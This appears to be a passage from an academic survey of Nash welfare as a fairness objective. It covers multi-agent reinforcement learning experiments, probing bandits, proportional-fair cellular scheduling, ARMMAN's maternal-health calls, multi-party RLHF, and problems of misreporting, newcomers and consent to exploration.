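| Sum of values | about 40 | two of the seven | near 0.8 |

The Gini index measures inequality. It is 0 if everyone gets the same amount, and with seven agents it cannot exceed 6/7, or about 0.86. If only two of the seven pick apples, a value of 0.8 means one of them gets about four fifths of the harvest.

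The fair objective surprisingly produced three times as many apples as the sum objective, which is supposed to maximize the total. The agents trained on the sum failed to find a good policy for their own objective, since the policy with 120 apples scores better on it. The experiment is therefore evidence that proportional fairness can be easier to learn, not that the fairest policy is also the most productive.

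Xu and colleagues suggest this happens because, when agents maximize the sum, each one's updates include the rewards of the other six, which often have little to do with what it just did. The agents get stuck in specialized roles, and some do nothing useful. Proportional fairness gives less weight to apples picked by successful agents and more to apples picked by agents that rarely get any.

A second comparison also points to a learning problem. Xu and colleagues varied the altruism level, which is the weight each agent puts on the others' log values. With their Fair MAPPO algorithm, agents collected the most apples at a level of 0.7. Full altruism, where all agents maximize Nash welfare together, gave the fewest apples and the most inequality, although the Gini index stayed between about 0.05 and 0.2 at every level. The noisier Fair MAA2C algorithm did best at 0.5. If the agents optimized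 perfectly, no other level could yield higher Nash welfare than full altruism.

The shaded bands show the minimum and maximum over a rolling window of 50 runs, so they reflect fluctuations during training and cannot replace independent repetitions. Xu and colleagues note that apples grew back too fast for seven agents to compete seriously. They recommend testing the sum objective with stronger algorithms, such as HAPPO.

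The later paper by Xu and colleagues compared $\alpha$-fair versions of HATRPO and HAPPO with the original versions, which maximize total reward. The fair versions produced more equal outcomes on CleanUp, but they had only a "minimal" advantage in apples collected. The threefold gap in the first paper was therefore probably due mostly to a weak baseline.

In the second game, Common Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave enough of them unpicked. The fair versions collected slightly more apples than the originals and again had a lower Gini index.

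Raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1.5 generally made outcomes more equal, but training became unstable above 1, the value that corresponds to Nash welfare. If we ignore the small offset in the objective, an agent with a tenth of another's value gets about 3 times the other's weight at $\alpha=0.5$, 10 times at 1 and 32 times at 1.5. With weights this uneven, one agent that learns badly can dominate everyone's updates.

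Fair MAPPO has no convergence proof, yet it matched $\alpha$-fair HATRPO on Common Harvest and seemed to do better than both new algorithms on CleanUp. The convergence theorem for $\alpha$-fair training doesn't cover the practical algorithms, so these results don't contradict it. But they give practitioners little reason to prefer a method just because an idealized version of it has a proof.

Both papers measure outcomes mainly by total apples and the Gini index, which can miss an agent left with nothing, the case to which Nash welfare is most sensitive. If six agents pick 20 apples each and the seventh picks none, the total is 120 and the Gini index is only 0.14, within the range that counted as fair in the first paper, but Nash welfare is zero. In the first paper's comparison with the sum objective, the counts for each agent rule out such an outcome, but the two summary measures alone could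 not.

### Testing arms before assigning them

*Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* studies a problem in which a decision-maker assigns agents to different arms instead of pulling one arm for all of them. In its main example, a dispatcher assigns taxi drivers to zones of a city, with at most one driver per zone. Before each assignment, she may probe some zones to find out what every driver would earn there in that round.

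Suppose there is one driver and two zones, each of which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Without probing, the driver's expected reward is 0.5. If the dispatcher probes one zone and sends the driver to the other when the first has no reward, the expected reward rises to $0.5 + 0.5\times0.5 = 0.75$. But probing takes time. If one probe reduces welfare by 10%, the expected reward is 0.675, which is still higher than without probing. A second probe would reduce welfare further without improving the choice of zone.

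For a set $S$ of probed zones and assignment probabilities $\pi_{j,a}$, the objective is

$$\big(1-\alpha(|S|)\big)\;\mathbb E\Big[\prod_j\Big(\sum_{a\in S}\pi_{j,a}R_{j,a}+\sum_{a\notin S}\pi_{j,a}\mu_{j,a}\Big)\Big].$$

Here $R_{j,a}$ is the reward that probing reveals for driver $j$ in zone $a$, $\mu_{j,a}$ is the driver's mean reward there, and $\alpha(|S|)$ is the share of welfare lost to probing.

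When the reward distributions are known, a greedy algorithm chooses the zones to probe. It adds one zone at a time, always the one that most increases an upper bound on the logarithm of the welfare available from probed zones. It then ranks the resulting sets after subtracting the cost of probing, and compares them with not probing at all. The stated guarantee is a fraction

$$\frac{e-1}{2e-1}\cdot\frac1\zeta \approx \frac{0.39}{\zeta}$$

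of the best possible welfare, where $\zeta\ge1$ allows for looseness in the upper bound.

This guarantee can't be right for the algorithm as published. Welfare never exceeds 1, so its logarithm is never positive, and a close upper bound on the logarithm is at most slightly above zero. The algorithm compares this bound directly with the welfare of not probing, which is positive and not a logarithm. With 12 drivers who each have an expected reward of 0.5, for example, it would compare about $-8.3$ with about 0.0002 and not probe. Not probing can be far worse than 39% of the optimum. If a driver can choose between 100 zones that each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.01, the driver's expected reward is 0.01 without probing and 0.63 if the dispatcher probes them all, before the cost of probing.

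The formulas also fix the assignment before the probe results are known, although in the text the dispatcher makes it afterwards. If the drivers' rewards are independent, probing would then have no immediate benefit, because it would not change the expected product. Both problems may be slips in the write-up that are not in the authors' code.

When the distributions are unknown, the learner first tries every driver in every zone. In each later round, it runs the greedy algorithm on its estimates, probes the chosen zones and assigns drivers using optimistic estimates of the means. With $M$ drivers and $A$ zones, the stated regret bound is of order $\zeta(\sqrt{MAT}+MA)$, up to logarithms. This is $\zeta$ times the bound that Jones and colleagues proved without probing, although the paper claims that probing improves regret by a constant factor. The bound also doesn't follow from the greedy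 guarantee, because an algorithm that secures only 39% of the best welfare may lose a fixed amount in every round, and its regret would then grow in proportion to $T$.

The experiments ran for 3,000 rounds, with either 12 drivers and 8 zones or 20 drivers and 10 zones. When rewards were 0 or 1 with means between 0.3 and 0.8, the algorithm's regret was 60% lower than that of greedy probing followed by random assignment in the smaller problem and 80% lower in the larger one. It was 85% and 88% lower, respectively, than that of random probing and random assignment.

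Those competitors assign drivers at random, so comparisons with them show the value of a good assignment, not of probing. Only the comparison with the algorithm of Jones and colleagues, which never probes, tests the value of probing. With rewards drawn from six values between 0.3 and 0.8, probing reduced regret by 65%. Even this comparison favours probing, because regret is measured against the best policy that can probe. A learner without probes can't match that policy even when it knows every mean, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

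The paper also used records of New York yellow taxis from 2016, but only the pickup locations are real. The authors placed the vehicles at random, kept them there and rewarded each one for being close to its assigned pickup point. The simulated drivers have no earnings, and how well a driver does depends on his random position. Because there are more drivers than zones, at least a third of the drivers get no zone in every round, so the assignment can be fair only if drivers take turns.

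### From simulated agents to real ones

The bandit experiments do not include the hardest problems for the geometric mean, in which some agent gets almost nothing from every arm. The simulated means average 0.96 in one experiment and are at least 0.3 in the other, so good performance in these experiments is not evidence that the lower bound is too pessimistic.

In a simulation, the programmer also decides what counts as a reward. In CleanUp, the reward depends only on apples, not effort, so an agent that spent half the episode cleaning the river and picked 17 apples counts as being as well off as one that picked 17 and never cleaned. Whether that is fair to the cleaner depends on whether cleaning is a burden, which can't be determined from the game's scores.

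The set of agents is fixed in these experiments. At one decision per minute, 500,000 rounds take almost a year, during which a real group would lose and gain members. Each new member adds an unknown mean reward for every arm, and the learner starts with equal estimates for all arms. A learner that needs tens of thousands of rounds to become useful might never do so if the group changes faster than that.

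Real agents may also lie about their rewards. Suppose agent 1 gets 1 from arm 1 and 0.5 from arm 2, while agent 2 gets 0 from arm 1 and 1 from arm 2. The Nash-optimal policy always pulls arm 2, which gives agent 1 a reward of 0.5. If she reports that she gets 0 from arm 2, the policy pulls each arm half the time, so her expected reward rises to 0.75 and agent 2's falls from 1 to 0.5. Jones and colleagues' simulated agents can't lie this way, because the program passes their true rewards to the learner. The CleanUp agents choose their own actions, but the experimenters set their altruism level, and a self-interested participant would set her own to zero.

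## Deployed systems and the use of Nash welfare as a fairness specification

Mobile networks have maximized a form of Nash welfare since the early 2000s. A base station sends data to many phones and must choose which one to serve in each short time slot. Proportional-fair scheduling makes this choice to maximize the sum of the logarithms of the users' average data rates, which ranks outcomes in the same order as Nash welfare. The conditions that make proportional-fair scheduling work are a useful standard for judging other proposed uses of Nash welfare.

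### Choosing a phone for each time slot

*Convergence of Proportional-Fair Sharing Algorithms Under General Conditions* (Kushner and Whiting, 2002) analyses the rule that Qualcomm proposed for its High Data Rate system. Before each 1.67-millisecond slot, the base station uses measurements of a pilot signal to determine how much data $r_i$ it could send to each user $i$. It also keeps a running average $\theta_i$ of the data each user has received per slot, and it serves the user with the highest ratio $r_i/\theta_i$.

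This rule is a gradient step on the sum of logarithms. After each slot, every average moves a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way towards what the user just received, which is $r_i$ for the user served and 0 for everyone else. The derivative of $\log\theta_i$ is $1/\theta_i$, so if the station serves user $k$ out of $N$ users, the sum $\sum_i\log\theta_i$ changes by about

$$\varepsilon\Big(\frac{r_k}{\theta_k}-N\Big).$$

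Only the ratio depends on the station's choice, so the best choice is the user with the highest ratio.

Suppose the first of two users could receive 10 units in the next slot and has averaged 20, while the second could receive 3 and has averaged 4. The ratios are 10/20 = 0.5 and 3/4 = 0.75, so the station serves the second user, although the first could receive more than three times as much data. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the product of the two averages falls from 80 to 79.0, compared with 78.8 if the station had served the first user. The product falls either way because both users have poor reception in this slot.

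Over many slots, the rule serves each user when her reception is good relative to what she usually gets. Suppose user 1's rate is 10 or 30 with equal probability, and user 2, who is further from the station, independently gets 1 or 3.

| Rule | User 1's average | User 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| Take turns | 10 | 1 |
| Serve the highest current rate | 20 | 0 |
| Serve the highest ratio of current to average rate | 12.5 | 1.25 |

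Both users get 25% more than they would by taking turns. The ratio axiom is useful in practice here because the rule treats both users the same, even though user 2's rates are a tenth of user 1's.

Kushner and Whiting prove that, for small $\varepsilon$, the averages settle close to a unique equilibrium, and that no other rule achieves a higher long-run value of the objective. Their proof covers a modified ratio, $r_i/(d_i+\theta_i)$ with a small positive $d_i$, because the original ratio means little when all averages are close to zero. The modified rule maximizes $\sum_i\log(d_i+\theta_i)$.

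The same approach works for other objectives. *On the asymptotic optimality of the gradient scheduling algorithm* (2005) considers a scheduler that chooses among random sets of options to maximize a concave function of long-run average rates. Stolyar's solution weights each option's immediate gains by the current slope of that function. *Selective Fair Scheduling over Fading Channels* (2018) applies this to the $\alpha$-fair family by ranking users by $r_i/\theta_i^{\alpha}$. At $\alpha=0$, the station always serves the user with the highest rate, and at $\alpha=1$ the scheduling is proportionally fair.

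Proportional fairness can also arise without a central scheduler. In *Rate control in communication networks*, Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) study senders that share network links and adjust their own rates. The paper's algorithms generalize a scheme in which a sender raises its rate by a fixed amount while the network is clear and cuts it by a proportion when the network is congested. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan prove that the rates are stable around an optimum that satisfies proportional fairness.

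Proportional-fair scheduling is still in use. *Energy Efficient Downlink mMIMO Using Dynamic Antenna and Power Adaptation* (2026) calls it "widely adopted". *Practical RIS Gain without the Pain via Randomization and Opportunistic Scheduling* (2026) used the OpenAirInterface 5G software for its experiments, which schedules users this way.

The problem suits Nash welfare for several reasons. The station can measure the rates, and a rate of zero has an obvious meaning, so nobody has to choose a zero point. A user who loses one slot can get another within milliseconds, so the difference between fair prospects and fair outcomes is unimportant. Slow learning is also tolerable at this pace, since the 25,000 rounds that Jones and colleagues' algorithm needed to pull ahead in simulation would take 42 seconds.

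However, the station's problem differs from the bandit problem because the station knows every user's rate before it chooses, and each slot benefits one user instead of giving everyone a reward from a shared arm. The success of proportional fairness is therefore evidence that a system can maximize Nash welfare in practice, but it provides little evidence about whether one can learn to do so from bandit feedback.

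### Phone calls to mothers in India

The stakes for each person are higher at ARMMAN, a non-profit in India that sends automated voice messages with health information to pregnant women and new mothers. Some women stop listening, and health workers can phone only a limited number each week to encourage them to start again. A bandit algorithm helps ARMMAN decide whom to phone.

In this problem each woman is both an arm and an agent. The model is a restless bandit, so an arm's state can change even when nobody pulls it. In *Optimistic Whittle Index Policy* (2022), a woman is in the engaging state if she listens to more than 30 seconds of a message, which lasts a minute on average. The algorithm calculates a Whittle index for each woman, which is the smallest subsidy for not phoning her that would make phoning and not phoning equally good. Health workers then phone the women with the highest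 indices.

*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) tested the system on about 23,000 women, starting in April 2021. The algorithm chose whom to phone in one group, a second group received calls in rotation, and the third received none. Each of the first two groups got about 225 calls a week for seven weeks, enough to reach a fifth of its members. The staff making the calls did not know which group each woman was in. Engagement fell in all three groups, but by about 30% less in the algorithm's group.

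*Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) gives the system's objective as the long-run number of engaged beneficiaries, which is a sum. The system maximized neither Nash welfare nor the minimum, although Mandal and Gan cite maternal healthcare as a case for maximizing the minimum.

The choice of objective could change who gets a call. Suppose a call would raise one woman's chance of engaging from 0.6 to 0.9 and another's from 0.1 to 0.3. Maximising the sum of their chances would send the call to the first woman, because her chance rises by 0.3 and the second woman's by 0.2. If the programme maximised the product instead, the second woman would get the call, because her chance triples while the first woman's rises by half. But a woman whose chance rises from 0.01 to 0.02 would also be chosen over the first woman under the product, and a programme with few callers may reasonably refuse to use a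 call on a gain of one percentage point.

Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023) studied this alternative in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*. They treated groups of people as the agents and developed algorithms for max-min and Nash welfare, including a greedy method for Nash welfare that adjusts for unequal group sizes. In simulations, including one of a digital health programme, the algorithms produced considerably more equal results than the usual objective without a large loss in total reward. The simulations are evidence that the calculation is feasible, but they do not show that it would improve a field programme.

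### Language models trained on several people's preferences

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains the model to produce responses like the preferred ones. The standard statistical model assumes that person $n$ prefers response $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_n(y)-u_n(y'))}},$$

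where $u_n$ is her utility. In the usual pipeline, the developer pools everyone's comparisons and fits a single reward function to them.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) derives the effect of such pooling when each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response. On average, the trained model affects everyone as if it answered each query by drawing a labeller at random and following their choice. In the example with camps of four and six, ten perfectly consistent labellers would produce a 40/60 lottery, which is also the Nash optimum. If the four got 0.2 from the other arm, they would still choose their own arm every time, so pooling would still give 40/60, but the Nash optimum would be 25/75.

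Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, instead learn a separate reward function for each party. They assume that the functions share a small set of features, so one party's comparisons also help to estimate the others' rewards. The learner then chooses the policy that maximizes Nash welfare or another welfare function. Because it has only a fixed set of recorded comparisons, it can't correct an overestimate by collecting more data, as a bandit learner can. It therefore uses pessimistic reward estimates, which are low where data are scarce. They prove that the loss in welfare shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, as long as the data cover the kinds of responses that a good policy would give. Learning several reward functions requires more data than learning one.

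Comparisons also lack information needed to maximize Nash welfare. They depend only on differences in utility, so adding a constant to all of one person's utilities leaves her answers unchanged but can change the Nash-optimal policy. The designer has to choose her zero point because the data cannot determine it. Maximizing the sum of utilities requires only differences on a common scale, which the statistical model supplies by assuming that everyone's answers are equally noisy for a given difference in utility. That assumption is questionable, but if it holds, comparisons are enough to maximize the sum, though not the product.

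Wojtowicz and colleagues set each person's zero point at the welfare they would get if the model chose between responses by a coin flip. This natural default works badly with the Nash product. If two people's preferences are exact opposites, one person's gain over the coin flip is the other's loss, so no policy can make both gains positive. A Nash-optimal policy could then achieve a product of at most zero, however much everyone else could gain.

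They did not test Nash welfare, but they tested other rules on real people's preferences about who should receive a kidney, where a charity should send donated food, which language-model responses are better, and whom a self-driving car should spare in a dilemma like the trolley problem. The rules include maximizing total welfare, pooled RLHF, and random dictatorship, in which a randomly chosen person's preferences decide. For the language-model responses, which 2,387 people had compared, all three rules left some people worse off than a coin flip would.

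A fourth rule maximizes total welfare subject to a floor for each person, which Nash welfare does not impose. The floor removes these losses by design, but raising it lowers average welfare, mostly because it protects a few people whose preferences conflict with those of the rest.

Random dictatorship resembles the procedural fairness rule of Caiata and colleagues, since both give everyone an equal chance of deciding. Its cost in total welfare was lowest where people mostly agreed:

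| Decision | Welfare lost compared with the maximum total | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language-model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donation | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

Welfare functions can also guide which preferences a developer collects in the first place. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who can afford human labels for only some comparisons and has an AI system predict the rest. A person's utility $U_i$ is then the accuracy of the labels that represent her. One version of their objective is a weighted sum of $\log(U_i+\varepsilon)$, with a fixed offset $\varepsilon$. To a first approximation, the best next question is the one with the highest value of

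$$\frac{w_i\,s_{ij}}{U_i+\varepsilon},$$

where $w_i$ is the person's weight and $s_{ij}$ is the estimated error that asking her question $j$ would remove. This is the base station's rule with accuracy in place of data.

Their main experiments used a plain average and an objective that is more averse to inequality than Nash welfare. With human labels for 20% of comparisons, training on the second objective closed 75–86% of the average gap in predictive accuracy between models trained only on AI labels and models trained only on true labels. The preferences in those training experiments were synthetic. Accurate labels ensure that the developer knows what a person wants, but the trained model can still decide against that person every time.

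None of the papers discussed here reports that a developer has trained a publicly available language model to maximize Nash welfare.

### Deciding who counts as an agent

Engineers use a fairness specification to determine what a system should maximize, and outsiders can check the system against it. A Nash welfare specification has to start with a list of agents, because Nash welfare is the product of those agents' utilities.

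A group can gain influence by adding entries to the list of agents. If each of the four agents in the smaller camp registered twice, that camp would have eight entries to the other's six, and the Nash-optimal probability of its arm would rise from 40% to 57%. If the designer listed each camp as one agent, the probability would be 50%. Anyone missing from the list has no influence. A base station counts connected devices, so someone with two phones counts twice, but this matters little because the gain is only a slightly faster download.

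The best reply is that a designer can verify identities and use a weighted product, in which the exponents set how much each person or group counts. Other rules need such weights too, but designers often leave them implicit. In pooled RLHF, as Wojtowicz and colleagues point out, the composition of the labelling pool already determines whose preferences count. A weighted product at least makes the weights explicit, so people can object to them. It doesn't settle who should choose the weights, which Wojtowicz and colleagues leave as a question of governance.

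Max-min is less sensitive to false registrations, because duplicating an agent doesn't change the minimum. A designer who can't verify identities therefore has a practical reason to prefer it.

### Measuring the right reward

Nash welfare avoids comparing units between people, but it still needs a reward that reflects what each person cares about, and even an exact measurement can fail to do so. *Scaling 5G-TSN Bridges* (2026), which studies industrial 5G networks, notes that the plain proportional-fair rule can't distinguish between types of traffic on the same device. A machine's control signal and a routine status report both count simply as data, although a delay may be serious only for the control signal. The paper also evaluates a version that adds weights for priority and delay limits. Similarly, the maternal-health system rewards listening to a message, and the field study was designed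 to measure only engagement, not health.

A system's estimates of utilities can be poor when it has to infer them from choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a model to some of each person's choices and checked how often it predicted the rest correctly, a test in which guessing would be right half the time.

| Decision | Comparisons per person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 87.8% |
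| Food donation | 45 | 79.5% |
| Language-model responses | 57 | 74.5% |
| Trolley problems | 69 | 60.1% |

Some of this error comes from the respondents. When the kidney survey repeated a question, they changed their answer 6.9% of the time. The estimates of how one person's participation affects another's welfare were even less stable. Estimates from two random halves of each person's trolley-problem answers had a correlation of only 0.08. For kidney allocation, with seven times as many comparisons per person, the correlation was 0.90.

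Nash welfare magnifies errors in the estimated rewards of badly off agents because it weights each agent by the inverse of her reward. If an agent's true reward is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.05, she gets twice the weight she should. The same absolute error for an agent with a reward of 0.8 changes her weight by less than 7%.

These problems are a reason to use Nash welfare for narrow, countable goods such as rides, appointments and hours of water supply, which have a natural zero and records that people can check. General satisfaction with a language model has no natural zero and no such records. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that the 15-dimensional description of preferences in the language-model data is a convenience for exposition.

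### Truthful reports

Some people may exaggerate their reports if they know the reports influence a decision. The ratio axiom prevents the simplest form of exaggeration, since multiplying all of one's reported rewards by ten leaves the Nash-optimal policy unchanged. If the policy were chosen to maximize the sum of rewards, the same exaggeration could decide the outcome.

An agent can still gain by understating the value of a compromise, as an earlier example showed, and the gain depends on how much it understates that value. In that example, two agents each get 1 from their own favourite arm, 0 from the other's favourite and 0.9 from a third arm, the compromise.

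| What agent 1 says the compromise is worth to her | Agent 1's true expected reward | Agent 2's true expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (the truth) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | about 0.94 | about 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If she claims 0.2, the learner pulls her favourite arm 37.5% of the time to compensate her for a loss she doesn't have. Claiming 0 backfires because the learner then abandons the compromise. An agent who doesn't know what the others will report takes a risk by lying, but she may still lie.

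Each agent has less influence when there are more agents, but still has some. In the version of the camps example where the four get 0.2 from the larger camp's arm, truthful reports give the four's own arm a probability of 25%. If one of the four claims to get nothing from the larger camp's arm, that probability rises to about 31%. If all four do, it rises to 40%, and each of the six expects 0.6 instead of 0.75.

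A designer can remove the incentive to lie by choosing another rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a rule is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by lying, only if each person in effect picks her favourite from a menu that her own report can't change. Random dictatorship meets this condition, and so does deciding each query by a suitable vote. But both ignore how strong people's preferences are, and that information is what makes compromises possible. The table above gives one estimate of the welfare lost under random dictatorship, 16–42%, though this is relative to the highest total welfare, not the Nash optimum.

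A less drastic option is to limit how much a lie can change the result. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe an approximately strategyproof RLHF method by Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues. It estimates preferences from noisy, possibly manipulated labels and combines the estimates using a median. An extreme report moves a median less than it would move an average. This work shows what labellers could gain by lying but does not measure how often they lie.

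Agents can still mislead a system that relies on measurements if they supply those measurements. A base station, for example, relies partly on phones' reports of their reception. Suppose two phones have equal and constant reception, and one reports twice its true rate. If the station's running averages count only the data it delivers, the dishonest phone's ratio of reported rate to average is twice as high as it should be, and it gets two thirds of the slots. If the averages use the same inflated reports, the exaggeration cancels and each phone gets half. Phones also report a rank indicator, which tells the station how many parallel data streams they can receive. *PRB Starvation at Slot Time via Rank Indicator Inflation* (2026) treats inflating this indicator as an attack on the scheduler's memory that can leave users short of radio capacity.

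### People who join and leave

Kushner and Whiting point out that newcomers are difficult to handle even for a base station. A new user with an average of zero has an enormous ratio, so the station serves her even when her reception is very poor.

Suppose ten users with equal, constant rates share a station that updates its averages with $\varepsilon = 0.001$. An eleventh user who joins with an average of zero would get about the next 95 slots, until all eleven averages were equal. That takes 0.16 seconds, which is too short for users to notice. If the same rule assigned a meeting room once a day, the newcomer would get the room every day for about three months.

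Kushner and Whiting recommend starting each newcomer with an estimate of her long-run average, which requires information about people like her. The maternal-health programme has this information because its planners sorted the women into 40 clusters and estimated how each cluster responds to calls (*Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle*, 2022). A new participant could start with the estimates for her cluster. Ding and colleagues also found that their trained models predicted the preferences of simulated people outside the training data better than models trained on randomly chosen labels did.

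Estimates borrowed from earlier users are least reliable for people unlike any of them, and those are often the people a fairness rule should protect. A designer can correct the estimates as a newcomer's own data arrive, but if people leave before then, the system is fair only to typical members of each cluster.

Engineers choose $\varepsilon$ to track changing radio conditions, but in a system that allocates housing or medical appointments, it would determine how long a past disadvantage counts. An average over the system's whole history compensates long-standing users for old losses at the expense of newcomers, who did not benefit from those losses. An average weighted toward recent outcomes treats newcomers better but disregards those losses.

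### Consent to the costs of exploration

None of the deployed systems above explores as a bandit algorithm does, by pulling arms that may harm someone. The base station measures reception before it chooses whom to serve. For cases where measuring takes up time, *Joint Channel Probing and Proportional Fair Scheduling in Wireless Networks* (2010) has the station decide which users to probe, and proves that the combined probing and scheduling rule still maximizes the proportional-fair objective. The time spent probing is a small loss compared with the harm of trying a bad policy on people.

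The maternal-health system estimated its parameters from past records. *Optimistic Whittle Index Policy* presented a method that learns while it makes calls, but tested it only in a simulation built from ARMMAN's data. A drawback of the field study was that the women in the comparison group received no service calls. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026), a report on five years of the project, describes a later study that compared two ways of training the prediction model and also included a group without live calls.

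The learner could instead explore in a simulator without harming anyone, but the simulator would have to accurately model the rewards the learner doesn't know. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists reliance on accurate simulators among the main limits on reinforcement learning's successes, along with brittleness and sensitivity to settings. Past records are also limited because they contain no information about arms that nobody has tried.

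A designer could instead limit exploration and announce the limit in advance. If the system follows an accepted policy in 95% of rounds and explores in the other 5%, no agent can expect to lose more than 5% of what that policy gives her, because rewards can't be negative. People can understand such a limit and agree to it. But learning then takes 20 times as many rounds as it would with continuous exploration. In the earlier example with 20 agents, Jones and colleagues' algorithm needs 1,400 pulls of each arm to tell a mediocre arm from a perfect one, which would take 28,000 rounds per arm under this limit.

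The limit also applies to expected rewards, so a single bad round can still do lasting harm. A missed warning about a pregnancy complication may do such harm, unlike a slow download. For decisions with that risk, the designer would have to exclude dangerous arms before learning starts, and the people affected would need a say in which arms those are.

Consent is harder to justify when the population changes, because people who get worse outcomes during exploration may leave before anyone benefits from it. Residents of a housing estate who stay for decades might accept a year of experiments with the heating schedule in return for better schedules afterwards. Patients who stay for a week have no such reason to accept experiments, because what the system learns from them benefits later patients.
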